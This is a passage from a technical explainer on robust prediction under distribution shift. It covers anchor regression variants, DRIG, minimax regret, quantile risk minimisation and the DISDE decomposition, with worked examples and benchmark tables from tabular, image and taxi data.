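The CVaR version has lower error than anchor regression with γ = 10 in both kinds of environment. Ordinary anchor regression would not match the CVaR version with any other γ, since it cannot bring the error in the rare environments below 2.69.

The comparison with group DRO is less clear-cut. Group DRO has the lowest maximum error because that is what it minimises, but it achieves this by allowing more error under the rare shift, up to the level in the noisier common environments. Londschien regards this as a flaw, because no model can remove the noise in Y. A developer who cares about total error in the training environments might still prefer group DRO, while the CVaR version is better suited to one who expects the shifts to recur in places with different noise.

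Londschien also tested the method on yellow taxi trips in New York. The models predicted the logarithm of the total charge from distance, duration, time of day and similar inputs, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. The training data were about 6 million trips from July 2019, and the test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while leaving the mean error about the same. This held for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks. However, Londschien used the April data to match the mean errors, so the result shows that a better trade-off existed but not that a developer could have found it in 2019.

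The CVaR version has no advantage when the shifts follow an elliptical distribution, such as a normal distribution. It is then equivalent to anchor regression with a larger γ, but its estimates are noisier. Sampling error also inflates the squared mean residuals of environments with few observations, so these environments can end up in the tail even if they have hardly shifted.

### Interventions on the noise

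Anchor regression learns only from differences in averages. If two hospitals have the same average exposure but exposure varies more at one of them, it learns nothing from the difference. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, use such differences in a method called DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients). They let the whole distribution of the noise change between domains, including the noise in Y and the effects of hidden variables. DRIG minimises

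R_0 + γ Σ_e ω_e(R_e − R_0)

where R_0 is the risk in a reference domain and the weights ω_e add up to 1. Let S_e be the matrix of average squares and products of the noise terms in domain e. For a linear model, the objective equals the worst-case risk over all test noise whose own matrix is at most S_0 + γ Σ_e ω_e(S_e − S_0).

In one of their examples, the second domain adds a random amount to X, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, so its average square is 1.25. With equal weights on the two domains, ordinary least squares covers added amounts with an average square of up to 0.625. The limit is 1.125 for anchor regression with γ = 5, 1.25 for group DRO and 3.125 for DRIG with γ = 5. Group DRO has no parameter for raising its limit. DRIG can also cover shifts in more directions. With two domains, anchor regression covers at most two directions, however many variables the intervention affected,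 while DRIG covers every direction if every variable received extra noise.

With two equally weighted domains and γ = 5, the DRIG objective is 2.5R_1 − 1.5R_0, which has a negative weight, as REx does. The causal model removes two of the difficulties with such weights, because it ensures that some population has this risk and that the objective is convex. Both results require the reference domain to have the smallest noise matrix, which rules out a second hospital where exposure varies more but the outcome varies less. Shen and colleagues also prove their guarantee under a somewhat weaker condition.

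### Training data from one environment

All of these methods need an anchor or several domains. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, create environments from a single data set. They assume that Y = g₀(X) + ε, where g₀ is the causal function and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X). The mean squared error of g₀ is then the same for patients with low and high predictions. If a model g has a higher mean squared error at some levels of its predictions than at others, it cannot be g₀.

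To check this, the method selects the patients whose prediction is below a threshold s, which amounts to creating a synthetic environment, and compares the model's error on them with its overall error. It repeats the comparison for every s and combines the squared differences into a penalty T(g). Training minimises E[(Y − g(X))²] + λT(g). Yang and colleagues prove that this objective equals a worst-case risk over reweightings of the patients by their predicted value, minus a term that grows with the strength of the reweighting. Some weights can be negative, so for real populations the objective is in general only an upper bound.

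Reweighting by prediction leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so the guarantee covers only a form of covariate shift. Protection against other interventions depends on the method finding g₀, which requires the further assumption that every other function with a penalty of zero is uncorrelated with ε. This assumption cannot be tested from the data, and it fails if X and Y are jointly normal and least squares differs from g₀. The least-squares error is then independent of the inputs, so the least-squares solution has a penalty of zero and the method keeps it for any λ.

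In a simulation with non-normal noise, one input caused Y and the other was an effect of Y. Least squares had an error of 2.86 on data like the training data, but its error rose to between 8.9 and 13.9 after three changes to the effect's equation. The new method with a very large λ and the causal function both had an error of about 4.0 throughout.

Yang and colleagues also predicted the activity of one gene from that of nine others in human cells. The training data included untreated cells and up to ten environments, each with one of these ten genes suppressed. The test data came from the 50 environments where least squares did worst, out of those in which researchers had suppressed other genes. The table gives the mean squared error in the worst test environment, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data.

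| Interventions in training | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | New penalty | DRIG and new penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | not applicable | 1.113 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

When there are few interventions, most of the benefit comes from the penalty, which barely improves as more are added. DRIG improves steadily and is ahead of the penalty alone by the time there are five. These figures are optimistic for every method with a tuning parameter, because the researchers chose the settings that did best on the test data. Without interventions, the best λ was always the largest one they tried, and they have no rule for choosing λ from training data.

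### When knowing the interventions is not enough

Knowing the correct class of interventions may not be enough to find the minimax rule, because the rule depends on the true causal model. Several models can produce the same training data but give different results under an intervention. Christiansen and colleagues identify three ways this can happen.

An intervention can tie an input directly to a hidden variable. Suppose disease severity H has an unknown standard deviation σ and affects the drug dose X and the outcome Y only through H/σ. The training data then have the same distribution for every σ, so no amount of them can reveal its value. If a new hospital sets the dose equal to H, the best coefficient on X is β + 1/σ, where β is the causal coefficient. With β = 1, that is 2 for σ = 1 and 11 for σ = 0.1. Any coefficient other than β can have an arbitrarily large error, depending on σ.

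An intervention can also move the inputs outside the range of the training data. If the causal function could be any continuous function, its values there are unknown and the excess risk has no limit, much as in the earlier argument about unseen inputs. Generalisation is possible again if the function is assumed to continue in a straight line outside the training range. A limit on the slope also helps. If the slope is never more than K, every test input is within a distance δ of some training input, and all the interventions make the inputs independent of the hidden variables, then extending the causal function from the training range has an excess worst-case risk of at most 4δ²K².

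The third problem is that the anchor may take values outside its training range. Suppose the anchor is the distance from a factory, and the new hospital is further away than any in training. If exposure could be any continuous function of distance, the developer cannot tell how far exposure will shift. When a hidden variable affects both X and Y, every rule except the causal one can then predict arbitrarily badly, even if Y is a linear function of X. Extending anchor regression beyond linear models therefore requires strong assumptions about the anchor's effects.

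One response is to take the worst case over the causal models as well. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) does this for linear models with hidden confounders, by maximising the risk over all model parameters that fit the training distributions. The ranking of robust methods then differs drastically from their ranking when the training data determine the risk.

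### Bounds from a causal graph

Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, apply the same idea without assuming linearity. The developer draws a causal graph of the variables and marks those whose mechanisms may differ between each training domain and the target. The method then searches for the highest target risk among all causal models that are consistent with the graph, reproduce the training data and keep the unmarked mechanisms the same between each training domain and the target. The graph and the data define the uncertainty set, so the developer doesn't have to choose a radius.

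For discrete variables, the search covers every possible model exactly. With one binary input and a binary label, the hidden factors can affect the label in only four ways, by fixing it at 0, fixing it at 1, making it copy the input or making it the opposite of the input. Combining these with the two input values gives eight probabilities per domain, and a linear program finds the worst target domain. In one example, a classifier had error rates of 11% and 6% in two training domains, and its highest possible error rate in the target was 18%. For images, neural networks replace the table of probabilities. A second algorithm trains a classifier by repeatedly generating data from the worst target domain and adding it to the training set.

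A graph can also show that the causal rule is more conservative than necessary. Jalaldoust and colleagues compare three classifiers in a simulation. The first uses the causes of the label and a feature whose mechanism can change. Its error rates are 1% and 4% in the two training domains, but 90% in the worst target domain consistent with the graph. The causal classifier, which uses only the causes, has an error rate of 20% in every domain. The third uses only an effect of the label, and the mechanism that produces this effect stays fixed. Its worst-case error rate is about 5%, the lowest that any classifier can achieve under these assumptions. Likewise, in the earlier drug-dose example, a developer could rely on the dose if they knew that the new hospital prescribed in the same way.

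They also computed worst cases for Colored MNIST, using a graph in which the mechanism that determines colour can change. The table compares their error rates with those derived from the test accuracies Krueger and colleagues reported for the standard test domain.

| Method | Error in the standard test domain | Worst-case error given the graph |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83% | 95% |
| Group DRO | 78% | 90% |
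| IRM | 33% | 65% |
| Training on grey images | 27% | 25% |

Group DRO's worst-case error is 12 percentage points above its benchmark error. The gap for IRM is much larger, and its worst-case error exceeds the 50% expected from random guessing. In the standard test domain, 10% of the colours still match the label, but the causal graph also allows a target domain in which almost none do. Part of the difference may come from training, because the two groups of researchers trained their own models. The algorithm that trains against the worst target reached about 25% error, the best possible, but it used the causal graph, which the other methods cannot do.

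## Regret and quantile objectives as softer worst cases

DRO evaluates a model by its highest risk over whatever uncertainty set the developer chooses. One common complaint is that a domain where the outcome is inherently hard to predict can dominate training even when the model already does about as well there as any model could. Another is that the worst domain may be too unlikely to justify the loss of accuracy elsewhere that comes from protecting it.

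### Noisy domains and regret

Suppose the lowest risk any model in the class can reach is 0.40 at one hospital and 0.05 at another. At the first hospital, the diagnosis depends largely on information missing from the records. A developer is choosing between two models.

| | Noisy hospital | Other hospital | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of model A | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Risk of model B | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
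| Regret of model A | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Regret of model B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The worst-risk rule, which is group DRO, picks A. It saves 0.04 at the noisy hospital and accepts five times the lowest possible risk at the other. Regret is a model's risk in a domain minus the lowest risk possible there, and a rule that minimises the largest regret picks B. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose this objective:

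min over f of sup over Q in U of [R_Q(f) − inf over g of R_Q(g)]

In their own example, the task is to guess a number with the lowest squared error, and the only guesses allowed are 0.3 and 0.6. The number is always 0.1 under the first distribution, and 0 or 1 with equal chances under the second. DRO picks 0.6 because its risk is slightly lower on the second distribution (0.26 instead of 0.29), even though its risk is much higher on the first (0.25 instead of 0.04). The largest regret is 0.21 for a guess of 0.6 and 0.03 for a guess of 0.3. If every guess were allowed, DRO would choose 0.5, the mean of the second distribution, and minimax regret would choose 0.3, the midpoint between the two means.

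*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions under which subtracting the lowest possible risk removes the noise exactly. Let f_e(x) be the average outcome for inputs x in domain e, and suppose the noise around it has constant variance σ_e² within the domain. The mean squared error of a model f is then E_e[(f_e(X) − f(X))²] + σ_e². If the model class contains f_e, the lowest possible risk is σ_e², so the regret is just the first term.

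They also prove that the largest regret over all mixtures of the training domains equals the largest regret in any single one. The lowest risk for a mixture is at least the weighted average of the domains' lowest risks, because the same model must be used for all of them. A model's regret on a mixture therefore cannot exceed the weighted average of its regrets on the component domains. If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, the guarantee extends to new domains whose f_e is a mixture of the training ones, however noisy those domains are. Squared error has no such guarantee, since a new domain may be noisier than any in training.

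Freni and colleagues' experiment on Californian house prices may show the noisy-domain problem in real data. Their method grows an ordinary random forest, then resets the leaf predictions to minimise the largest squared error across the training counties. In each of five splits, they trained on 20 counties and tested on five others. The error on the worst test county was lower than with an ordinary forest in four splits (0.586 instead of 0.765 in one split). In the fifth, it rose from 0.525 to 0.653. The test counties in that split were relatively easy to predict, and Freni and colleagues suggest that such counties have little influence on the maximum.

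### Learning with regret

To minimise the largest regret, the developer first has to train a separate model for each domain to estimate the lowest possible risk there. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm then alternates between training a model on the current weighted mix of domains and applying the group DRO update to the weights, with regret in place of loss. DoReMi, the method for choosing mixtures of text, uses a single reference model as its baseline, which takes less compute than training one for each domain.

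The guarantee covers a finite list of test distributions, each of which reweights the training distribution by at most a factor of B. With n examples, the learned model's largest regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by a term of order B/√n, leaving aside the complexity of the model class and the length of the list. For squared error and a convex model class, the term falls to order B/n if some model has almost no regret on any distribution in the list. Agarwal and Zhang prove that DRO's worst-case risk cannot generally converge faster than 1/√n, even for squared error. Label noise makes a model's measured loss vary, but the difference in loss between two similar models varies much less.

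Regret can also help inside a Wasserstein ball. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) compares methods by their largest regret over such a ball. Minimax regret has the best possible rate, and ERM's regret can be arbitrarily large. DRO matches the best rate when there are few outcomes to predict, but with many inputs and outcomes it can be worse by a factor that grows with the square root of their number. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies minimax regret to reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn a goal that fits its training tasks but isn't the intended one. Regret suits this setting because the available reward differs between tasks.

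The regret rule has its own weakness, which Agarwal and Zhang illustrate with three models.

| Model | Risk in domain 1 | Risk in domain 2 | Largest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks the second model, whose risk is 0.01 lower than the third model's in domain 1 but 0.50 higher in domain 2. DRO picks the third model, which Agarwal and Zhang consider arguably the right choice. The two rules differ because regret in domain 1 is measured against the first model, which is perfect there but useless in domain 2, and no acceptable model can come close to its risk in domain 1. Without the first model, the lowest risk in domain 1 would be 0.50, and minimax regret would pick the third model too. A model that nobody would use can therefore change the choice between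 the other two. The same can happen if a flexible model overfits a small domain and makes the lowest possible risk there look too low.

Minimising regret also does not remove spurious features that correlate with the label in the same direction in every training domain. Regret subtracts each domain's lowest achievable risk, which is a fixed baseline, and Arjovsky and colleagues' result for group DRO already covers such baselines.

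### Explained variance as a baseline

A second baseline is the risk of predicting zero for everyone. The developer then maximises the smallest value across domains of

E_e[Y²] − E_e[(Y − f(X))²]

which is the variance that the model explains if the outcome has mean zero. According to Freni and colleagues, Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed this in 2015 for linear models. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend it to any kind of model. Their uncertainty set fixes the target's input distribution, which they estimate from unlabelled target data, and lets P(Y|X) be any mixture of the training domains' conditionals.

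With two domains, the rule that minimises the largest squared error is a weighted average of f₁ and f₂. The weight on f₁ is

1/2 + (σ₁² − σ₂²)/(2D), where D = E[(f₁(X) − f₂(X))²]

cut off at 0 and 1. If the noise variances differ by D or more, the model copies the noisier domain and ignores the other. Minimax regret gives both domains a weight of 1/2. The explained-variance rule picks the mixture of f₁ and f₂ closest to zero.

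Suppose a single input has mean 0 and variance 1, and a one-unit increase in it raises the outcome by a different amount at each of two hospitals. The table shows the coefficient each rule gives.

| Effect at hospitals 1 and 2 | Noise variance | Squared error | Regret | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Equal | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | Higher by 4 at hospital 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | Higher by 4 at hospital 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
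| −1 and 3 | Equal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The explained-variance rule keeps only the part of the effect that the hospitals share. When the effects have opposite signs, it sets the coefficient to zero, because any other coefficient would do worse at one of the hospitals than always predicting zero. This makes it more cautious than the regret rule. Because it uses a prediction of zero as its baseline, adding a constant to every outcome can also change the solution.

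Wang and colleagues prefer the explained-variance objective to regret mainly because it is easier to compute. If the developer believes the target's mixing weights lie in some convex set, the explained-variance solution can be found with a standard quadratic program, while finding the regret solution can be NP-hard. Both are easy to compute when the set includes all mixtures of the training domains. Regret can also give the developer's belief too much influence. If the set is a small ball around a best guess, with distance measured by how much the predictions change, the regret solution is the best guess itself, whatever the radius.

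### When a fixed baseline is not enough

Both baselines are the same for every model, so they can only remove noise that affects all models equally. Londschien points out that the baselines fail when the noise in the inputs differs between domains, because the variance of the prediction error then depends on how heavily the model relies on those inputs.

For example, suppose that exposure has variance 1 and raises lung damage by 1 per unit at both hospitals. The first hospital records exposure exactly, and the second records it with a measurement error of variance v. If the noise in the outcome has variance σ² at both, a rule that multiplies recorded exposure by b has risks of

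(1 − b)² + σ² and (1 − b)² + vb² + σ²

With v = 3, the best coefficients are 1 and 1/4. The second hospital has the higher risk whenever b is not zero, so minimising the largest risk gives 1/4. The explained-variance rule gives the same answer, because the outcome has the same variance at both hospitals and the baselines cancel. Minimax regret gives a compromise of 1/2, but this still depends on the noise and falls to 1/3 if v rises to 8. Anchor regression and its CVaR version respond less to differences in noise because they put extra weight only on each domain's average error.

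### Quantiles of risk over domains

The second complaint concerns probability, which DRO leaves out when it replaces a distribution over domains with a list. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, bring the distribution back. They assume that training and test domains are independent draws from one distribution over domains, so the risk of a model at a new hospital is a random number. The objective is

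min over f and t of t, subject to Pr(R_e(f) ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the share of domains in which the model may exceed the limit t. (Eastwood and colleagues write α for what is 1 − α here.) At α = 0.5 this is the median risk, and at α = 0 it is the worst case, apart from domains of probability zero.

Suppose there are 20 equally likely hospitals. Model A errs on 8% of patients at 19 of them and 40% at the last, while model B errs on 15% everywhere. The worst-case rule picks B. With α = 0.1, the quantile rule leaves out each model's two worst hospitals, so A's error is 8% and the rule picks A. It would still pick A if A were wrong about every patient at the last hospital.

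CVaR over domains accounts for the size of the failure by averaging risk over the worst α share of domains. For A, this average is (40% + 8%)/2 = 24%, so CVaR picks B. As α falls to zero, CVaR becomes group DRO. It is also a worst case over distributions, taken over all reweightings that multiply each domain's weight by at most 1/α. The quantile is not such a worst case, because it ignores each model's worst domains, which can differ from model to model. Both objectives use raw risk, so both can favour noisy domains, as Londschien notes.

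In practice the developer has only m measured risks for each model, one per training domain. The algorithm places a small normal distribution around each risk, adds these into a smooth curve, reads off the quantile and takes a gradient step to lower it. The smoothing extends the curve beyond the largest training risk. A simpler version fits a single normal distribution to the risks. If they average 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the estimated 90% quantile is 13.8% and the 99% quantile is 17.0%.

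This version penalises the standard deviation of the risks, and the penalty grows without limit as α goes to zero. In that limit, the method selects the predictor with the lowest risk among those with equal risks in every domain, as V-REx does with a strong penalty. Eastwood and colleagues show that, for linear models, this can recover the causal coefficients from a baseline domain and one intervention that sets each input to a constant, whereas Krueger and colleagues required three such interventions. Like REx, the method can fail to recover the coefficients when the noise in Y differs between domains.

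Their main guarantee is that the estimated quantile is close to a true quantile at a slightly different level, for all models in the class at once. More patients per hospital make the risk estimate more accurate, and more hospitals bring the level closer to the intended one. If the share of domains below a given risk changes smoothly with that risk (Lipschitz continuity), the error in the level shrinks roughly as m^(−1/3), where m is the number of hospitals, so halving the error takes eight times as many hospitals.

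### Experiments with many domains

The most informative test used iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which each camera is a domain. It has 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing, with 182 animal species to identify. The table gives the loss on the test cameras.

| Method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
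| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training for the 90% quantile gave the lowest 90% quantile, and training for the 99% quantile gave the lowest loss on the worst camera. Group DRO was worse than ERM even on the worst camera. But training for the 90% quantile also gave a lower median than training for the median, and a lower mean than ERM. If the test cameras were a large random sample from the same source, ERM should do well on the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few, or that the test cameras may be harder than random draws, which would violate the method's assumption.

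The second large data set contains molecules, with 44,930 training domains and 43,793 test domains. With α = 0.01, the loss in the worst test domain fell from 16.04 for ERM to 7.16, but the mean loss rose from 0.051 to 0.053 and the 90% quantile fell only from 0.13 to 0.11. The domains have 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst domain's loss may reflect one or two unusual molecules.

On Colored MNIST, the quantile method reached 71.4% on the test domain, about the same as V-REx (71.6%) and far above group DRO (29.0%). All the networks were first trained with ERM, and without this pretraining the quantile method reached 53.4%. The method succeeded here by making the risks equal across the training domains. The result is weak evidence about quantiles, because there were only two training domains and the test domain was nothing like a draw from the same source as those two.

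### What the quantile assumes

Quantile risk minimisation does not assume a particular kind of shift. Hospitals can differ in their scanners, patients or diagnostic criteria, provided that future hospitals differ from each other in the same ways as the training hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues see this as an advantage, since developers often cannot justify or test an assumption such as covariate shift. They describe how a developer could satisfy the condition on future hospitals by choosing 100 American hospitals at random, collecting and labelling data from them, training with the desired α, and deploying the model at every hospital in the country.

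They acknowledge that real domains are rarely independent draws and that the guarantee could fail at new hospitals. Hospitals that agree to share data are also likely to differ from those that do not. Domains can also change over time, and no sample of the online retailer's earlier months would have shown how likely its promotion was.

Even with perfect random sampling, a few domains give almost no information about a high quantile. The chance that none of m hospitals comes from the worst 10% is 0.9^m, which is 66% for four hospitals. A 95% chance of including at least one requires 29 hospitals, or 299 for the worst 1%. With three or four hospitals, the estimated 90% quantile depends mostly on the shape and width of the curve that the developer places around each risk. α still controls how cautious the model is, but it can't be reliably interpreted as a probability. Many standard benchmarks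 also have too few domains. Eastwood and colleagues used DomainBed data sets with four or six domains each, so they compared only average accuracy on them, which was 64.1% for the quantile method and 63.3% for ERM.

### When to keep the strict maximum

The quantile objective lets the model fail in a share α of domains, and training tends to give up those that are hardest to serve. If 5% of hospitals are children's hospitals and α is 0.1, a model can be useless for children without any effect on the objective. A developer who finds this unacceptable, however rare such hospitals are, should keep minimising the maximum loss, at least over the groups that need protection. CVaR is only a partial substitute because, with α = 0.1, children's hospitals make up at most half of the tail, so better results at the other hospitals in the tail can offset worse ones for children.

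Regret can be the wrong measure for a similar reason. The whole error affects patients, including the part that no available model could avoid. In the first example, if a regulator allows a model only at hospitals where its risk is at most 0.42, A qualifies at both hospitals and B fails at the noisy one. A high unavoidable risk can also mean that a hospital's records lack the information needed to diagnose its patients. Regret subtracts that risk, which hides a problem that better data might solve.

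The maximum also doesn't require a distribution over domains. If a competitor or fraudster can influence where or how the model is used, past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones, because a rare failure can become common once someone has a reason to cause it.

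## Which shifts occur in real data and how the methods perform

Choosing an uncertainty set means guessing how future domains will differ from the training data. With labelled data from a new domain, researchers can check that guess by measuring how much of a model's drop in accuracy comes from a change in the distribution of inputs and how much from a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

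### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduce a method for this called DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition). Let R_P(x) be a model's conditional risk at input x under the training distribution and R_Q(x) its conditional risk under the target. The overall risks in the two domains differ both in the inputs they average over and in the relation between inputs and labels. To separate the two, DISDE uses a third distribution of inputs, S, which covers what the domains have in common:

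E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]
= (E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)]) + E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)] + (E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)])

The first and last terms measure X-shift because only the input distribution changes. The middle term measures Y|X-shift because P(Y|X) changes while the input distribution stays fixed. The density of S is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where both domains have many examples.

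Suppose 80% of patients at the training hospital are young and 20% are old, with the proportions reversed at the target hospital. The shared distribution S is then half young and half old. A model errs on 5% of young and 20% of old patients at the first hospital, and on 10% and 30% at the second, so its overall error rate rises from 8% to 26%. On S, the error rate is 12.5% with the first hospital's conditional risks and 20% with the second's. The three terms are therefore 4.5, 7.5 and 6 percentage points. The first and third add up to 10.5 points of X-shift, and the second is the 7.5 points of Y|X-shift.

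No sample from S is available, so DISDE reweights the samples from the training and target hospitals. It trains a classifier to predict from the inputs alone which hospital a patient came from, adjusting for unequal sample sizes. Each patient's weight is the predicted probability of coming from the other hospital. In the example, young training patients get a weight of 0.2 and old ones 0.8. These weights cannot exceed 1 before rescaling, whereas the ratio q/p in ordinary importance weighting has no upper limit.

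The comparison works only for inputs that occur in both domains. If the training hospital has no patients over 90, R_P is undefined for them, and no amount of data can show whether the relation between their symptoms and diagnosis has changed. S gives these patients no weight, so DISDE attributes any extra errors on them to X-shift. The decomposition is not valid if the domains have no inputs in common.

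The split also depends on the choice of S. In the example, the Y|X term would be 6 points with the training hospital's mix of ages and 9 with the target's. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of a shared distribution and found that their qualitative conclusions changed little. The terms describe only the effect on one model's loss, so if the meaning of a feature changes but the model ignores that feature, DISDE may show no Y|X-shift.

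Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict employment from census data, using shifts whose causes they knew. The table gives each term in percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Training data and target | X-shift, training to shared | Shift in Y given X | X-shift, shared to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People up to 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
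| Too many people up to 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

Each diagnosis suggests a different remedy. When the training data contained nobody over 25, training on more samples from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were present but too rare, reweighting the existing data raised it from 69% to 80%. In the Maryland case, Cai and colleagues had deliberately removed education from the inputs. People in Maryland are better educated on average, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of having a job. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. The apparent change in P(Y|X) was largely a change in the distribution of education, which was missing from the data.

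### Concept shift in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), studied which shifts are common in practice. Their collection, WhyShift, has five tabular data sets. Three come from American census surveys and cover income, moving house and public health insurance. The other two cover traffic accidents and taxi rides. The domains are states, cities or years. They trained 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations and used DISDE to split the accuracy drop of the best-tuned XGBoost model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

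The table shows the seven settings selected for closer study. The last column shows how well accuracy in the source domain predicts accuracy in the target domain across all trained models, where 1 means a perfect linear fit.

| Task and shift | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to Y given X | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
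| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially by sampling Californians of different ages, because hardly any of the natural shifts were mainly X-shifts.

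The paper also gives a broader count of 169 source-target pairs with accuracy drops of more than 8 percentage points, and its introduction attributes 80% of these drops mainly to Y|X-shift. In the detailed results, Y|X-shift explains more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of the drop in 70.2%. The number of pairs behind these percentages is uncertain. The six natural settings have 50, 50, 3, 50, 13 and 3 possible targets, which add up to 169, but one of those pairs, 2010 to 2017, had a drop of only 6.4 points. Either fewer than 169 pairs passed the threshold or the count includes smaller drops. The main finding holds either way. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the 2024 revision of the paper, retains it and covers 60,000 configurations on five data sets.

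Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of the Y|X-shift. The subtitle of *When Shift Happens* (2025), "Confounding Is to Blame", gives a similar explanation. The move from California to Puerto Rico supports it. Using a simple decision tree, Liu and colleagues found that the relation between inputs and income differed most for college-educated people in fields such as business, law and education. These jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding the same variable made no significant difference for the move from California to South Dakota.

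Finding such a variable requires labelled data from the target, as DISDE itself does. More recent diagnostic tools have the same purpose but look for the people affected. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that first searches for subgroups on which the model performs unacceptably worse, then for the variables whose shifts explain the decline.

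### When accuracy in training predicts accuracy elsewhere

Earlier work had found that models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on shifted data, and that the relationship is often nearly linear. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, a developer can choose a model for an unseen hospital by testing candidates on held-out patients from the training hospitals.

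In WhyShift, the relation held fairly well for the two settings where X-shift dominates, with R² values of 0.75 and 0.84, and much less well for the other five. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that under X-shift a single model can be good in every domain, whereas under Y|X-shift a model may have to get worse in one domain to get better in another. But a larger share of Y|X-shift does not always mean a weaker relation. The taxi data have the highest share and an R² of 0.51, while the accident data have a share of 60% and an R² close to zero.

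The dissertation *Toward Robust, Reliable, and Generalizable Models for Tabular Data* is more favourable to ordinary model selection. In its studies of subpopulation shift and distribution shift, simple standard models with low error on the training distribution were as robust as any. This is compatible with WhyShift, because low training-domain error can be the best available guide across many tasks even if it explains only a fifth of the variation in target accuracy on a particular task, as it did for Puerto Rico.

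WhyShift covers only economic and traffic data, so a wider range of tasks would help to show how common each pattern is. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) offers 15 binary classification tasks from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and civic participation, each with its own shift.

### DRO on tabular data

WhyShift includes CVaR and chi-squared DRO, versions of both that discard outliers, and group DRO. These methods were competitive on the taxi, Hawaii and older-people settings and fell behind on the other four. The three successes include the purest X-shift and two of the strongest Y|X-shifts, so the type of shift does not explain where DRO did well. The rankings of the other methods also changed between settings. Tree ensembles such as XGBoost had high target accuracy in six of the seven settings, mainly because they were more accurate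 on the source data. Their accuracy fell about as much as other methods' did.

Liu and colleagues ran the DRO methods on neural networks and the methods for imbalanced data on XGBoost, so a difference between DRO and tree ensembles could come from the model type or the objective. They also allowed each method 200 configurations. DRO adds its own settings to those of the neural network, so the search covered its possible combinations less thoroughly.

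The 2024 revision concludes that the type of model and the choice of hyperparameters affect performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius, and that robust methods do no better than standard ones overall. Namkoong's talk on this research, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describes an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that varied the type of model, the distance, the radius, the kind of shift and the validation method. The type of model mattered most, and trees clearly performed best. The uncertainty set had an inconsistent effect, helping on one prediction task but not on another.

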